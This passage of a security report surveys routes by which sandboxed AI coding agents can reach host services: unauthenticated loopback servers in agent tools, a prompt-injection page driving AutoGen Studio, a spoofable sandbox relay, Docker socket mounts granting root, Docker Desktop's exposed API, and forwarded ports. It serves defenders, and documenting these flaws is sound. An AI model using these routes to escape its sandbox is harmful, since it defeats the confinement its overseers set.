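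In May 2026, Layani wrote that any website could make the connection silently. Chrome 147 had by then begun to ask for permission before such connections, so the description fits browsers without this restriction better than an up-to-date Chrome. The browser's prompt would not have affected a program on the laptop. According to Oasis Security, the server gave full access to anything that completed a valid WebSocket handshake on its port, and a sandboxed command with access to loopback could do that as easily as a browser.

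Like Cline, the coding agent OpenCode omitted the check. OSV's *GHSA-vxw4-wv6m-9hhh* (2026), published that January, describes how OpenCode automatically started a local server that let callers run arbitrary commands without authentication. The person who found the flaw had written to the developers in November 2025 and received no response.

OpenClaw's control interface, which it calls the gateway, required callers to present a password or a long random token. But for connections from localhost, the gateway did not limit or record failed password attempts, and it approved new devices without asking the user. In a laboratory test, Oasis Security made hundreds of guesses a second from a web page, fast enough to try a list of common passwords in under a second. Once a guess succeeded, the page had administrator control over the agent and, through it, over its paired devices.

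The attack required a human-chosen password, since guessing at that speed would not find a long random token. Oasis Security described the result as equivalent to full compromise of the workstation, which also assumes a typical OpenClaw installation, where the agent can run commands and read the user's messages. The developers rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. The acceptance check failed here because the gateway treated local callers as trusted and skipped the ordinary precautions that make a password useful.

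### A browser that the agent controls

AutoGen Studio is a tool for building prototypes with AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for multi-agent systems. In June 2026 Microsoft described AutoJack, a chain of three weaknesses in the tool's WebSocket interface for starting MCP servers. The interface accepted only connections whose Origin header named localhost. AutoGen Studio's general login check skipped the interface because its developers expected the interface to check logins itself, but it never did. The interface also ran any program named in a request, without checking it against a list of permitted programs.

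In Microsoft's demonstration, a developer asked an agent to summarize a web page, and the agent opened the page in a browser that it controlled. A script on the page contacted AutoGen Studio on the same machine, which then started the calculator under the developer's account. The script acted as soon as the page loaded, so the attack did not require tricking the model into running anything. Microsoft notes that its prompt injection filter might catch the text that lures an agent to such a page but would not intercept the script. The company reported no attacks outside its research.

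Microsoft's explanation of the first weakness is hard to reconcile with how browsers normally work. Microsoft says a page inherits a localhost identity when an agent on the laptop opens it. But a browser sets the Origin header based on the site the page came from, regardless of who is operating the browser, so a page from a remote site should have failed the check. Microsoft ran the demonstration as a local proof of concept, and the page may have passed because it came from the same machine. The check does not protect against an agent's code-execution tool, which Microsoft also lists as a possible caller, because such a tool can set the header itself.

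The other two weaknesses do not depend on that question. The interface accepted connections without a login even when login was turned on for AutoGen Studio, and an operation meant for starting MCP servers would start any program. AutoGen Studio's developers changed both. The interface now uses the normal login path, and the server stores the details of the program to be started under a one-time identifier instead of taking them from the connection request. The login path protects the interface only if the developer using AutoGen Studio has turned on one of the login modes.

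### Whether the affected builds were published

Accounts differ on who was exposed to AutoJack. Microsoft states that the affected code never appeared in a release on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store from which most people install Python software. It based this on a search of all 55 Python files in version 0.4.2.2, the stable release at the time, which found no trace of the interface. On this account, only developers who built the program from source code on GitHub were at risk.

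The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, downloaded two pre-release versions, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, from PyPI. Both contained the interface, which ran the program named in the request without authenticating the caller. pepy.tech's download statistics page, *autogenstudio*, dates 0.4.3.dev2 to 23 July 2025, almost a year before Microsoft's report.

The two inspections covered different versions, so their findings are compatible, but Microsoft's general statement is wrong. Some of the code in its report may come from one of the pre-releases. The report attributes the gap in the login check to "the version on PyPI" and quotes code that names the interface's path, but Microsoft found no mention of that path when it searched the stable release.

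The flaw probably affected few people. The standard installer, pip, ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so ordinary installations never had the flaw. The package has been downloaded more than a million times, but pepy.tech's total doesn't show how many of those downloads were pre-releases. When The Hacker News wrote about the flaw in June 2026, PyPI had no repaired build of the pre-release version, so people using it had to get the repaired code from GitHub.

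### Recognizing the caller inside a sandbox

The AI SDK is a toolkit for building AI applications. One of its components connects an application to the OpenCode agent, which runs in a sandbox, and relays the agent's requests to tools on the host. Those tools may look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services. This design is meant to let requests out of the sandbox, but only those the model has made.

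According to *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*, a July 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script, even if the process was not that helper. Untrusted code in the sandbox, such as a malicious package or build script, could therefore use the host's tools without a request from the model. The flaw affected only Linux and required an active session with at least one host tool. GitHub gave it a medium severity score of 6.3, well below the scores for Cline and DeepSeek Harness. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64650* (2026) describes the same mistake in the toolkit's component for Codex.

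Like the Host header in DeepSeek Harness, the command line was information about the caller that the caller could influence. In the AI SDK case, the approved helper and the malicious package were both inside the sandbox, so blocking the sandbox's access to the relay would also have stopped legitimate requests. The fix therefore had to change how the relay decided which requests to accept.

Version 1.0.28 removed the command-line test. The relay now accepts a request only with a short-lived, one-time authorization that matches the tool and input of a tool call the relay has observed from the model. This authorization is close to the capability that Hardy wanted for Tymshare's compiler.

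In the TechNadu interview *How a Cline Vulnerability Exposed a Growing AI Agent Security Gap*, Layani argues that every local listener should require a unique, short-lived token. A long-lived token would be simpler for a control interface, and it would have kept out the web pages in the Cline case. If the harness keeps the token in a file, a sandboxed agent may be able to read it, because sandboxes often restrict writing more tightly than reading. Microsoft recommends a stronger separation, with the agent's browser running under a different operating-system account from the developer's, or in a container or virtual machine.

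A leaked AI SDK authorization does less harm because it covers one request and soon expires. It shows that the model asked for a tool, but not that the developer would have wanted the model to use it. If prompt injection leads the model to request a deployment, the relay still receives a genuine request with a valid authorization.

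## The Docker socket and the container engine's API

Docker Engine would have been a bridging service on the clinic's laptop if sandboxed commands had been able to reach it. Developers often allow that access on purpose, because without it an agent cannot rebuild the site's containers or start its test database.

### What the socket accepts

The docker command turns what the user types into a request to the engine's API, the set of requests that Docker Engine accepts, and sends it through the Docker socket. The engine then builds the image, creates the container or runs a program inside an existing one. Any program that can open the socket can send the same requests without the docker command.

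Early versions of the engine listened on a loopback port instead. Docker switched to a Unix socket in version 0.5.2 because the port was prone to cross-site request forgery. A web page cannot open a Unix socket, and the operating system checks the socket file's permissions before it lets a program connect. On Linux, the socket belongs to root, the account with full control of the machine, but members of the docker group can also use it. Many developers join the group to avoid running every Docker command as root.

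Docker warns in its installation guide that the `docker` group grants root-level privileges, and that permanent membership gives every process in the user's login session access to the socket. The permission check identifies the account, not the program, so it has the same weakness as trusting loopback connections. The guide also offers a set-up in which the developer types a password to open a single terminal with Docker access. Docker says this will not contain malicious code running under the developer's account, because such code can tamper with scripts or shell settings the developer later uses in that terminal.

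### Why control of the engine is control of the host

Docker can share any host folder with a container without limiting what the container does there. According to Docker's security documentation, a caller can therefore start a container that includes the host's whole file system and can change any of it. The engine runs as root, and by default the kernel treats root inside a container as the same user as root outside, so the caller's own permissions don't limit what it can reach. For example, a program running under an ordinary account can use the engine to read a file that the account cannot open.

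On Linux, the engine's root rights make the socket more dangerous than the debugger, which has only the developer's rights. On Mac and Windows, Docker Desktop runs the engine inside a Linux virtual machine, and the engine has root rights only there. It can still mount the developer's own folders, which is how source code normally gets into a container. On the clinic's Mac, the engine's access to the laptop is therefore closer to the developer's than to root's, but it includes the SSH keys and cloud credentials.

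Docker works this way by design. Its documentation says that "only trusted users should be allowed to control your Docker daemon", the engine's background program, and calls this rule a direct consequence of Docker's features. Docker's *Access authorization plugin* describes the default as "all or nothing", which means that anyone who can contact the engine can use every command.

### Why developers mount it anyway

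A program in a container cannot see the host's Docker socket unless someone mounts the socket file inside the container. The same is true of OS-level sandboxes that build their own file tree.

Developers mount the socket for ordinary reasons. Image builds and Docker Compose both need the engine, and some test suites start their own containers. With Testcontainers, a popular library for such tests, a test can create an empty database, use it and delete it. Without the engine, an agent can edit these tests but cannot run them. Docker's other examples are build tools that create short-lived containers and deployment pipeline tools that manage containers.

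Creating a container is the operation these jobs need most, and it is also the one that can give access to the host. The same type of request can create a container for a test database or one that exposes the developer's home folder, depending on the settings.

### Why a read-only mount does not help

Mounting the socket read-only does not prevent an agent from changing containers. The option protects only the socket file. A program inside the sandbox can't delete or rename the file through that mount, but it can still open a connection and exchange data with the engine. Listing the running containers and creating a new one both require sending a request over that connection, and the mount option does not filter requests.

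LinuxServer.io's *linuxserver/socket-proxy* describes a program that filters requests to the engine. Its example mounts the socket read-only, but the program still needs a separate setting to control POST requests, which usually make changes.

A truly read-only API would still expose a lot of information. Anyone who can view a container's configuration can read its environment variables, where developers often put passwords.

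### ai-jail's automatic mount

ai-jail is an open-source tool that confines coding agents with bubblewrap, Landlock and other kernel features. Through version 1.15, it mounted the Docker socket inside the sandbox whenever the host had one. Users could turn this off, but ai-jail neither asked them nor warned them.

On 25 July 2026, a user called mdindoffer reported that an agent in the ai-jail sandbox could use the container engine to read any file on the host as root. ai-jail's protections, including a hidden home folder and rules against reading particular paths, had no effect because the engine read the files from outside the sandbox. The tool's author confirmed the report and released version 1.16.0 the same day.

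AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains why the tool originally mounted the Docker socket by default. Coding agents often need Compose to start a test database, and the automatic mount saved users some configuration. The tool's documentation had said that the default "favors usability". The author had known that the socket was dangerous "in the abstract" but had not recognized that exposing it by default was a vulnerability. The post now calls the default a design mistake.

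Since version 1.16.0, ai-jail has mounted the socket only if the user asks for it, and it warns that doing so effectively gives the sandboxed process root on the host. The warning is accurate, because the change did not limit what the engine can do. A developer who opts in is as exposed as before, and ai-jail's author still opts in for a few projects. mdindoffer had also proposed narrower access through a proxy that would accept mounts only from folders the agent could already write to. The author is considering this for a later release.

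### OpenClaw's unchecked settings

OpenClaw, a personal agent, had a harness that could run the agent's tools in a Docker container. The harness created the container from settings that included a list of host folders to mount. The agent had no direct access to the Docker engine, but the harness did, and it passed the settings to the engine without checking them.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces the flaw to code that treated the settings as coming from a trusted operator. A malicious plugin or an agent session able to write to the stored configuration could have changed them so that the harness mounted the Docker socket in the agent's own sandbox. Other settings could have joined the container to the host's network or disabled some of the kernel's protections.

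The harness was a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler, because it used its own access to the engine on behalf of whoever had written the settings. Docker's security documentation describes the general danger with the example of a web server that creates containers for its users. Such a program has to check its parameters especially carefully, because a malicious user could otherwise make it create any container.

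OSV's *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (2026), published on 18 February, rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.14. An attacker first had to influence the configuration or persuade an operator to paste in untrusted settings, so the attack was less direct than in ai-jail, where the socket was already in the sandbox.

Version 2026.2.15 added a validation layer that blocks mounts of sensitive system folders, the Docker socket and any parent folder that would expose the socket. It resolves alternative spellings of a path before comparing them. It also rejects settings that use the host's network or disable security profiles. The mount check relies on a list of forbidden paths, so it has the same limitation as the address lists in DeepSeek-TUI and Kimi Code. A list of permitted folders, like the one mdindoffer suggested for ai-jail, would avoid that limitation.

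The fix added 691 lines and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenClaw had relied on Docker's defaults for isolation and enforced nothing itself. The line count is weak evidence, since the new validation module accounts for only 208 of those lines. Better evidence is that the old code had no check to repair. Of the 470 OpenClaw advisories in the study, filed between January and April 2026, 39 concerned the container boundary, and 16 of those were rated high or critical.

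### Docker Desktop's exposed API

ai-jail and OpenClaw could both be made safer by keeping the socket out of the sandbox. In Docker Desktop, until August 2025, that was not enough.

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9074* (2025), Linux containers could use the engine's API over Docker Desktop's internal network without authenticating, whether or not the socket was mounted. A container could therefore control other containers, create new ones and manage images. On Windows, in some configurations, it could also mount the host's drive with the privileges of the user running Docker Desktop. INCIBE rates the flaw's severity at 9.3. An agent in an ordinary container, with no socket and no shared folders, would have had access to a bridging service without the developer knowing.

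Two settings that a careful developer might have relied on did not protect against the flaw. The internal route stayed open even when Docker Desktop's option to expose the API on localhost was off. Enhanced Container Isolation, a feature for business customers, blocks containers from mounting the socket, but the requests came over the network. Docker confirmed that this feature did not mitigate the flaw.

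Docker fixed the flaw in Docker Desktop 4.44.3, released on 20 August 2025. Official accounts differ on the type of flaw and the platforms affected. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Docker Desktop for Windows* (2025) classifies it as server-side request forgery (SSRF) and lists only Windows as affected, while ThaiCERT's *Docker Releases Patch for CVE-2025-9074 Vulnerability in Docker Desktop* (2025) also lists macOS. MITRE's *Docker Desktop allows unauthenticated access to Docker Engine API from containers* (2025) classifies it as exposure of a resource to the wrong sphere. MITRE's classification fits better than SSRF because a container could contact the engine directly, without making a server send the request. The MITRE record lists a public proof of concept but no active attacks.

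This was a bug, unlike the powers of the socket, because nobody had chosen to give those containers the API. But the danger was familiar, and Docker's documentation warns developers who deliberately open the API to a network that a firewall may keep out other machines and still leave the API open to containers. Docker requires these developers to protect the API with certificates, and the engine will not start if they try to expose it over the network without encryption.

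Besides the engine's API, Docker Model Runner, a Docker Desktop component that runs language models locally, has let containers act on the host. In April 2026, Docker fixed two flaws that let a container execute code on the host through Model Runner.

### What each remedy leaves open

Keeping the Docker socket out of the sandbox prevents an agent from reaching the container engine through it. A filtering proxy or an authorization plugin blocks some API operations, and a rootless engine runs every operation with fewer privileges.

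| Remedy | What an agent can still do through the engine | Work that fails or suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in mounting, left off | Nothing | Image builds, Compose and tests that start containers |
| Opt-in mounting, turned on | Everything | None |
| Proxy that filters by type of request | Anything the permitted types allow, including mounting host folders if it may create containers | The same work as with no socket, if the proxy refuses to create containers |
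| Proxy that also checks mounts | Create containers that use permitted folders | Projects that need other folders, and in some proxies builds and commands run inside containers |
| Authorization plugin | Anything the policy permits, and anything the plugin cannot see | Whatever the policy refuses, possibly for the developer as well |
| Rootless engine | Read and change the developer's own files | Some storage and network features, and network speed |

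**Opt-in mounting** is the simplest and bluntest remedy. It protects projects that don't need the engine, and ai-jail's old default exposed those projects for no benefit. Projects that do need the engine are still exposed, but the developer has knowingly chosen that risk.

Enhanced Container Isolation gives administrators finer control, letting them list which images may mount the socket and which commands those images may send through it. Docker Desktop checks an image's digest, a fingerprint of its contents, against that of the approved image, so another image can't gain access by using an approved name. The command list is less precise because it can only allow or forbid whole commands, such as building or uploading images. Docker notes that ordinary mounts of host folders continue to work under this feature, so an approved tool that can create containers can presumably still reach the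 developer's files. Docker Desktop 4.46.0 ignored the command restrictions altogether, and Docker fixed this in version 4.47.0 in September 2025.

A **filtering proxy** sits between the agent and the real socket and forwards only the requests that its rules permit. The developer keeps full access through the original socket. LinuxServer.io describes its proxy as a way to limit what programs such as Traefik can do. Traefik directs web traffic to containers and mostly needs to know which ones are running. A coding agent is harder to restrict this way because it needs to create containers.

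A simple proxy checks only a request's type and address, which are the same for a harmless test database and for a container that exposes the home folder. To tell them apart, the proxy has to read the settings inside the request. AkitaOnRails recommends proxies that can block arbitrary mounts, but even these may not parse everything the engine accepts. Sockguard, another socket proxy, does not inspect the contents of requests to build images or to run commands in existing containers, so it blocks both unless the user explicitly accepts them as unsafe. This default is sensible, but it prevents the image builds that led many developers to mount the socket.

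**Authorization plugins** do a similar job inside the engine itself. The engine sends each request to the plugin, and if there are several plugins, all must approve it. A plugin can read the settings for a new container and reject one that mounts a host folder. Open Policy Agent, a general tool for writing access rules, has a tutorial on using such a plugin to stop people from running insecure containers.

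The plugin has documented gaps. It does not inspect calls made through gRPC, a second protocol the engine supports, or the contents of requests in formats other than JSON, although the engine acts on both. If it approves a session for running commands inside a container, it does not inspect what passes through the session afterwards. Docker also takes the caller's name from an encryption certificate, which programs on the local socket do not present, so a policy strict enough for the agent will usually restrict the developer too.

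GitLab's *CVE-2026-34040* (2026) also describes a flaw in the mechanism itself: an oversized request could bypass the plugins because Docker had not completely fixed a similar flaw from 2024. GitLab rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10 but the likelihood of exploitation as low. Version 29.3.1 of the engine fixed the flaw, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34040* (2026).

**Rootless engines** run under an ordinary user account. Docker's *Rootless mode* describes how both the engine and its containers run inside a user namespace, a kernel feature that lets a process act as root inside it without being root on the host. An older option, user-namespace remapping, changes only the containers and leaves the engine running as root. Docker presents remapping as a defence against programs that break out of a container, but a caller who can send commands to the engine doesn't need to break out.

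A rootless engine protects the operating system and other people's accounts, which matters a great deal on a shared server. It helps less on a developer's laptop, where most of the valuable files belong to the developer. AkitaOnRails points out that an agent with access to the socket of Podman, a container engine that Red Hat designed to run without root, would gain the user's privileges and could, for example, overwrite the user's SSH folder. A rootless engine is therefore still a bridging service for an agent whose sandbox is supposed to keep it out of that folder.

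The drawbacks depend on the project. According to Docker's *Troubleshooting*, the rootless engine supports fewer ways of storing images, cannot use AppArmor (a Linux security system) and needs extra configuration to publish ports below 1024. Its networking is also generally slower. The booking site uses ports 3000 and 5432, so it would probably run without changes. Since version 29.5, a container can avoid the slower networking by sharing the host's network, but Docker cautions that this may be undesirable for security. It would also let the container reach the host's loopback services, including the debugger. AkitaOnRails reports that Podman's Docker-compatible socket works with many tools but not all, and names Testcontainers among those that have problems.

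Installing a rootless engine does not remove an existing root engine. Unless the developer also shuts down the root engine, its socket stays at the usual path, and a sandbox that mounts that path will mount the root engine's socket.

A rootless engine and a proxy that checks mounts work well together, because the engine limits the damage if the proxy lets a harmful request through. But the developer still has to maintain a policy for every project, which a private engine inside a microVM largely avoids. The clinic's developer may need neither setup if the agent only has to query the database. The developer can then start the database from an ordinary terminal and give the agent no access to the engine, though the agent will still need a way to reach the database's port.

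## Port forwarding and published ports

If the clinic's developer moves the agent into a container, the agent still needs to reach the database, and the developer needs to reach the page the agent is building. Port forwarding, which passes connections from a port in one place to a port in another, can do both. Developers use the term for connections into the container and for connections out of it, and the risks depend on the direction.

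### Which way the connection runs

Inward forwarding lets a program outside the sandbox connect to a server inside it, such as when the developer opens the cancellation page in a browser. The agent's server can reply, but the agent cannot use the forward to start a connection.

Outward forwarding lets a command inside the sandbox connect to a service on the host. This gives the agent reach, the first of the four conditions for a way out. It often meets the acceptance condition too, because the forwarding program makes the final connection from the host, so that connection appears to be local.

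Onward forwarding opens a port to the local network or the internet, so that the developer can try the site on a phone or show it to the clinic's manager. People on other machines can then connect to the port. OX Security warned that a stranger could control DeepSeek Harness through a port forwarded this way.

| Direction | Typical use | Who gains reach | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inward | The developer views the agent's work | Programs on the host, to a server in the sandbox | The server may take them for local callers |
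| Outward | The agent queries a database on the host | The agent | The service may take the agent for a local caller |
| Onward | A phone or a colleague opens the site | Other machines, and sometimes other containers | Callers through a tunnel may look local |

Forwarding a port doesn't change what the service behind it can do or whose rights it runs with. The debugger on the clinic's laptop can run code with the developer's rights whether or not anyone forwards its port.

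### Docker's published ports

Docker calls opening a container's port to the host's network "publishing". According to Docker's *Port publishing and mapping*, a published port listens on all the host's addresses unless the developer specifies one, which Docker calls "insecure by default". A developer who publishes the clinic's database to use a query tool on the laptop may also expose it to everyone on the same Wi-Fi.

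Publishing a port also opens it to containers on other Docker networks. On Linux, an agent in a container on a separate network cannot reach an unpublished database, but it can once the developer publishes the database's port on all addresses, even if the developer only meant to give a phone or a desktop tool access.

Other containers on the same Docker network can still connect to an unpublished port. On Linux the host can too, so an agent in an OS-level sandbox that shares the host's network could reach the database without any published port.

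The developer can publish a port only on the loopback address, or make loopback the default. Docker has separate settings for this default on its standard network and on networks that users create. Neither setting applies to services in Swarm, Docker's system for running containers across several machines. Those services always listen on all addresses.

Publishing a port on one of the laptop's ordinary network addresses gives less protection than publishing it on loopback. If the laptop passes traffic between two networks, a machine on the second network may still reach a port published only on the first. In Docker's routed mode, which exposes containers at their own addresses, Docker ignores the host address specified for a published port and logs a warning.

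Many supporting services don't need a published port. *Only expose application ports in devcontainers* (2026), the company Constructions-3D's rule for its own developers, allows them to publish or forward only the application's port. Databases and search servers stay on the Docker network, where the application finds them by name. A modest drawback is that developers whose tools pointed to port 5432 on localhost had to change their settings. If the clinic's developer followed the same rule, the agent could query the database from a container on the same network, and only port 3000 would be open on the laptop.

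### How a container reaches the host

Inside a container, "localhost" normally refers to the container itself, so Docker Desktop provides the name `host.docker.internal` for the host. A container can use this name to reach a part of its application that runs directly on the host. Docker prefers applications to run entirely in containers but accepts that this arrangement sometimes makes sense.

Docker's networking guide for Docker Desktop says `host.docker.internal` resolves to the host's internal IP address, which suggests that containers can't reach a service listening only on the host's loopback. But in the Docker forum thread *Connection refused on host.docker.internal*, a user says the name leads to the host's own 127.0.0.1. A reply in another thread, *A Docker container running on my Windows computer cannot call REST services*, adds that Docker Desktop proxies requests from Linux containers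 to the host's localhost. Windows containers get the host's ordinary address, and in that user's test, one could reach a server only when the server listened on all interfaces. The guide's example doesn't show whether containers can reach a loopback-only service, because it uses a Python web server that listens on all interfaces by default.

If the forum replies are right, an agent moved into an ordinary Docker Desktop container on the clinic's Mac could reach the debugger through the special name. Claude Code's default macOS sandbox blocks connections to the debugger. The container would therefore be worse than the sandbox in this respect, though it would separate the agent's files and processes more thoroughly.

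Docker Engine on Linux handles this differently. A developer can use the `host-gateway` setting (Docker, 2025, version 28 release notes) to give the host a name that points to its address on Docker's default virtual network. A service on the host that listens on all addresses will receive connections to that name, but one that listens only on loopback will not. The same project can therefore expose the debugger to an agent on a colleague's Mac but not to one on a Linux laptop.

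**Host networking** lets the container use the host's network directly. "Localhost" then means the same thing inside and outside the container, so the agent can reach every loopback service on the host. Servers in the container are also reachable on the host without anyone publishing their ports. This saves a little configuration but removes most of the network boundary that is supposed to confine the agent.

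Docker offers internal networks for containers that should have no outside connection. The host normally keeps an address on such a network, so a container there can still contact host services that listen on all addresses. Docker Engine 28 added an isolated mode in which the host has no address on the network.

| Network of the agent's container | Host service on loopback only | Host service on all addresses |
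|---|---|---|
| Linux, ordinary Docker network | Out of reach | Within reach, unless a firewall blocks it |
| Linux, internal network | Out of reach | Within reach, unless a firewall blocks it |
| Linux, internal network in isolated mode | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Docker Desktop, Linux container | Within reach, according to the forum replies | Within reach |
| Linux, host networking | Within reach | Within reach |

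Rootless engines block containers from reaching the host's loopback by default, although Docker added a setting in version 26.0 that allows it. Until version 29.8.0, released on 3 September 2026, the engine did not enforce this block with pasta, one of the programs that can provide a rootless engine's network, according to Docker (2026).

An agent in one of Docker's microVM sandboxes can reach a service on the host only if the developer permits the connection in the sandbox's network policy.

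### Editors and dev containers

A dev container holds a project's whole development environment, and the editor builds it from a configuration file in the project. The file has separate settings for publishing and forwarding ports. Development Containers' *Dev Container metadata reference* recommends forwarding in most cases. An application may need to listen on all addresses inside the container if its port is published, but it can listen on loopback alone if the port is forwarded, because the editor's tools relay the connection.

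Forwarding a container's port only to the laptop's loopback keeps it off the local network. However, a server that listens only on the container's loopback can ordinarily be called only from inside the container. Once the editor forwards its port, any program that can connect to the laptop's end can call it too. If the server trusts all loopback callers, it will also trust the laptop's browser and any other agent whose sandbox allows connections to the laptop's loopback.

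The list of forwarded ports can also include a service in a different container, such as the database on port 5432 in the reference's example. Forwarding that port puts the database on the laptop's loopback, which Constructions-3D forbids.

Editors also forward ports that nobody listed. By default, the editor notifies the developer, who can set it to forward a port silently or ignore it. If the same port number is already in use on the laptop, the editor may use another without notifying the developer.

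GitHub Codespaces, which runs development environments in the cloud, forwards a port when a program prints a localhost URL in the terminal. According to GitHub's *Forwarding ports in your codespace*, the port is private by default, and visitors to its web address must authenticate. The developer can open it to an organization or to anyone who knows the address. But when the developer uses the desktop version of Visual Studio Code, a private port is also available on the laptop's localhost, where programs on the laptop can connect without authenticating.

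When an editor forwards a port, the laptop's end usually listens on loopback, though some developers want it to listen on other interfaces too. In *Anysphere Dev Containers remote.localPortHost not honoured*, a user of the Cursor editor who wanted to test an application from another operating system complained that a setting meant to open forwarded ports on all interfaces had no effect. Because of the bug, the port stayed closed to other machines.

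### SSH and public tunnels

SSH can forward ports in either direction. Local forwarding opens a port on the developer's machine and passes connections to the remote side. Remote forwarding opens a port on the remote machine and passes connections back to the developer's side. If the clinic's agent ran on a rented server, the developer could use remote forwarding to give it access to the laptop's database. This would be outward forwarding over an encrypted connection. The encryption protects the traffic in transit but does not check which program on the server made the connection.

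OpenSSH, the most common SSH implementation, listens for forwarded connections only on the loopback interface by default. On a shared server, other users can still connect to the port.

Port rules don't cover SSH agent forwarding, which shares the socket of the program that holds SSH keys on the host, not a port. Unlike Docker's microVM sandboxes, Docker Desktop on Mac and Linux shares this socket with an ordinary container only if the developer mounts it.

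Public tunnels make a local port reachable from the internet. Visual Studio Code has a built-in tunnel that uses Microsoft's dev tunnels service. According to Visual Studio Code's *Port Forwarding*, the editor makes an outbound connection to Microsoft's Azure cloud and generally needs no firewall changes. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections will therefore not stop the tunnel. An organization can block the service's domain to prevent such tunnels.

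These tunnels are private by default, so a visitor must sign in with the account that created the tunnel. If the developer makes the port public, anyone with the link can use the service. The clinic's manager could then see the cancellation page without an account, and so could anyone the manager forwarded the link to. The development server's own checks determine how it treats these visitors.

Sometimes the developer doesn't need to forward a port. In a remote workspace, Visual Studio Code's integrated browser can show the agent's page by sending its web traffic over the existing connection, without opening a port on the laptop.

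### Loopback ports that neighbours could reach

Other machines normally can't reach a service on loopback unless someone forwards a port, but older versions of Kubernetes and Docker let them do so without the user's knowledge.

Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines (nodes). One flaw in it exposed services that NVD's *CVE-2020-8558* describes as "generally thought to be reachable only by other processes on the same host". Linux normally rejects traffic from a network if it is addressed to a loopback address. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the flaw to a kernel setting that relaxes this rule. The Kubernetes component kube-proxy enabled that setting on every node.

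Other machines on the same local network and containers running on the node could then reach the node's loopback services. Access from containers matters more for sandboxes, because a container could contact a host service that nobody had forwarded to it. According to Kubernetes' *[Security Advisory] CVE-2020-8558*, the danger was greatest for services that required no login because they were meant only for local callers. One of these was the Kubernetes API server, which controls the whole cluster and had an optional port that required no login. Kubernetes rated the flaw medium, or high where that port was open. It released fixes in versions 1.16.11, 1.17.7 and 1.18.4, and advised administrators who could not upgrade to add a firewall rule rejecting loopback traffic from outside the node.

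Docker had a problem on Linux that was narrower than the Kubernetes flaw because it affected only published container ports, not everything listening on the node's loopback. A container has its own network address as well as any port published on the host. Publishing to loopback restricted the host's port, but a neighbouring machine could still send traffic through the host to the container's own address. polarathene reported this on Docker 24 in *Publishing ports explicitly to private networks should not be accessible from LAN* and compared it with the Kubernetes flaw.

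Docker Engine 28.0.0 closed this route on 19 February 2025. It also began blocking direct connections from other machines to unpublished ports, which had been possible where the host's firewall was permissive. In a post nine days later, Docker (2025) described the release as hardening rather than a fix for a single vulnerability. The release notes, however, list the exposure of loopback ports as a security issue, which is the better description because developers who chose loopback had explicitly asked Docker to keep other machines out. Docker Desktop was not affected.

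The repair depended on firewall rules that other software could remove. In versions 28.2.0 to 28.3.2, reloading firewalld, a firewall manager used on some Linux systems, deleted Docker's rules, and Docker restored only some of them. OSV's *GHSA-x4rx-4gw3-53p4* (2025) explains that neighbours could then reach published ports again, including those published only to loopback. Unpublished ports stayed closed, and rootless engines were unaffected. Version 28.3.3 fixed the flaw in July 2025.

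In a related fault that lasted longer, Docker failed to restore rules when firewalld stopped or when it started after Docker. Docker's *release notes* (2026) list the fix under version 29.10.0, released on 16 November 2026, but don't specify which ports, if any, the fault exposed.

### Limiting what a forward opens

Binding to loopback is still the right default for a published port, and current versions of Docker block other machines on the local network from reaching a port bound this way. It does little to stop connections that a forwarder makes appear to come from the local machine. Docker Desktop's `host.docker.internal` name, host networking and a public tunnel can all give callers access to a service that listens only on loopback.

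Authentication is more reliable when the service itself performs it, because it then applies to every caller, whatever route they use. A tunnel's sign-in page checks only visitors who come through the tunnel. Authentication must also rely on a secret that the agent doesn't have. The clinic's database password is in the project folder, so it would keep out a stranger on the Wi-Fi but not the agent.

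Forwarded ports should close when the work ends. An SSH forward ends with its connection. Dev container tools stop the containers by default when the developer closes the window, which also closes their published ports. The developer can turn off this automatic stop, and a port listed in the project's configuration opens again in the next session. In Codespaces, the list applies to every new environment created from the repository, so an agent's changes to the configuration file deserve as careful a review as its changes to code.

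A **host firewall rule** can protect against mistakes in the other settings, but on Linux it has to be in the right place. In *Docker Network bypasses Firewall, no option to disable*, an old complaint on GitHub, one reply said that exposed ports were meant to be public and suggested closing them with a host firewall. Ordinary rules may not close them. Docker explains that its own rules handle container traffic first, so a rule added to the end of the general list for forwarded traffic may never apply. Docker provides a separate list, called `DOCKER-USER`, for the developer's rules. Docker replaces the published port number with the container's own before traffic reaches this list, so a rule that names only the published number may not match.

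Custom firewalls can also interfere with Docker's rules. In *Be careful, Docker might be exposing ports to the world*, Geerling describes servers where such a conflict exposed container ports to the internet even though they were configured to use loopback.

The `DOCKER-USER` list doesn't cover an agent's connections from a container to a service on the Linux host. The kernel treats these as incoming traffic, so the developer needs a rule for incoming connections from Docker's networks. On a Mac, Docker Desktop passes container traffic to the host as if it came from the Docker application, so a host firewall presumably cannot block the agent's container without blocking other containers too.

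## Development servers and debugging endpoints

The risk from an open port depends on the program listening on it. On the clinic's laptop, port 3000 leads to the development server, which so far has only returned the site's pages, and port 9229 leads to a debugger that runs any code it receives. But some development servers have a debugger built in, and others have had flaws that let callers read files or start programs.

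Most public warnings about these services concern developers in general and describe attacks by strangers on the network, hostile websites and malware that steals cookies. Only two of the flaws below, both in OpenClaw, affected a program that runs agents, and those advisories also describe outside attackers. A third, in MCP Inspector, affected people who build tools for agents. The warnings are still relevant to sandboxed agents, because the services were not meant to take requests from an agent that manages to connect to them.

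### What a development server does

A development server runs a site or app while its developers are still changing it. It reads the source files directly, watches them for changes and rebuilds the parts that a request needs. A production server runs the finished version for the public, usually from files built in advance. According to the *Server Options* documentation for Vite, a popular tool for building websites, Vite's server watches the project folder and updates the open page when a file changes.

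A development server needs to read the source code and run build tools, and it usually can do both because it runs under the developer's account. It often has no login because developers expect to be its only users. *Development Server*, a guide for the Python web framework Flask, warns that the framework's server is for local development only and "is not designed to be particularly efficient, stable, or secure".

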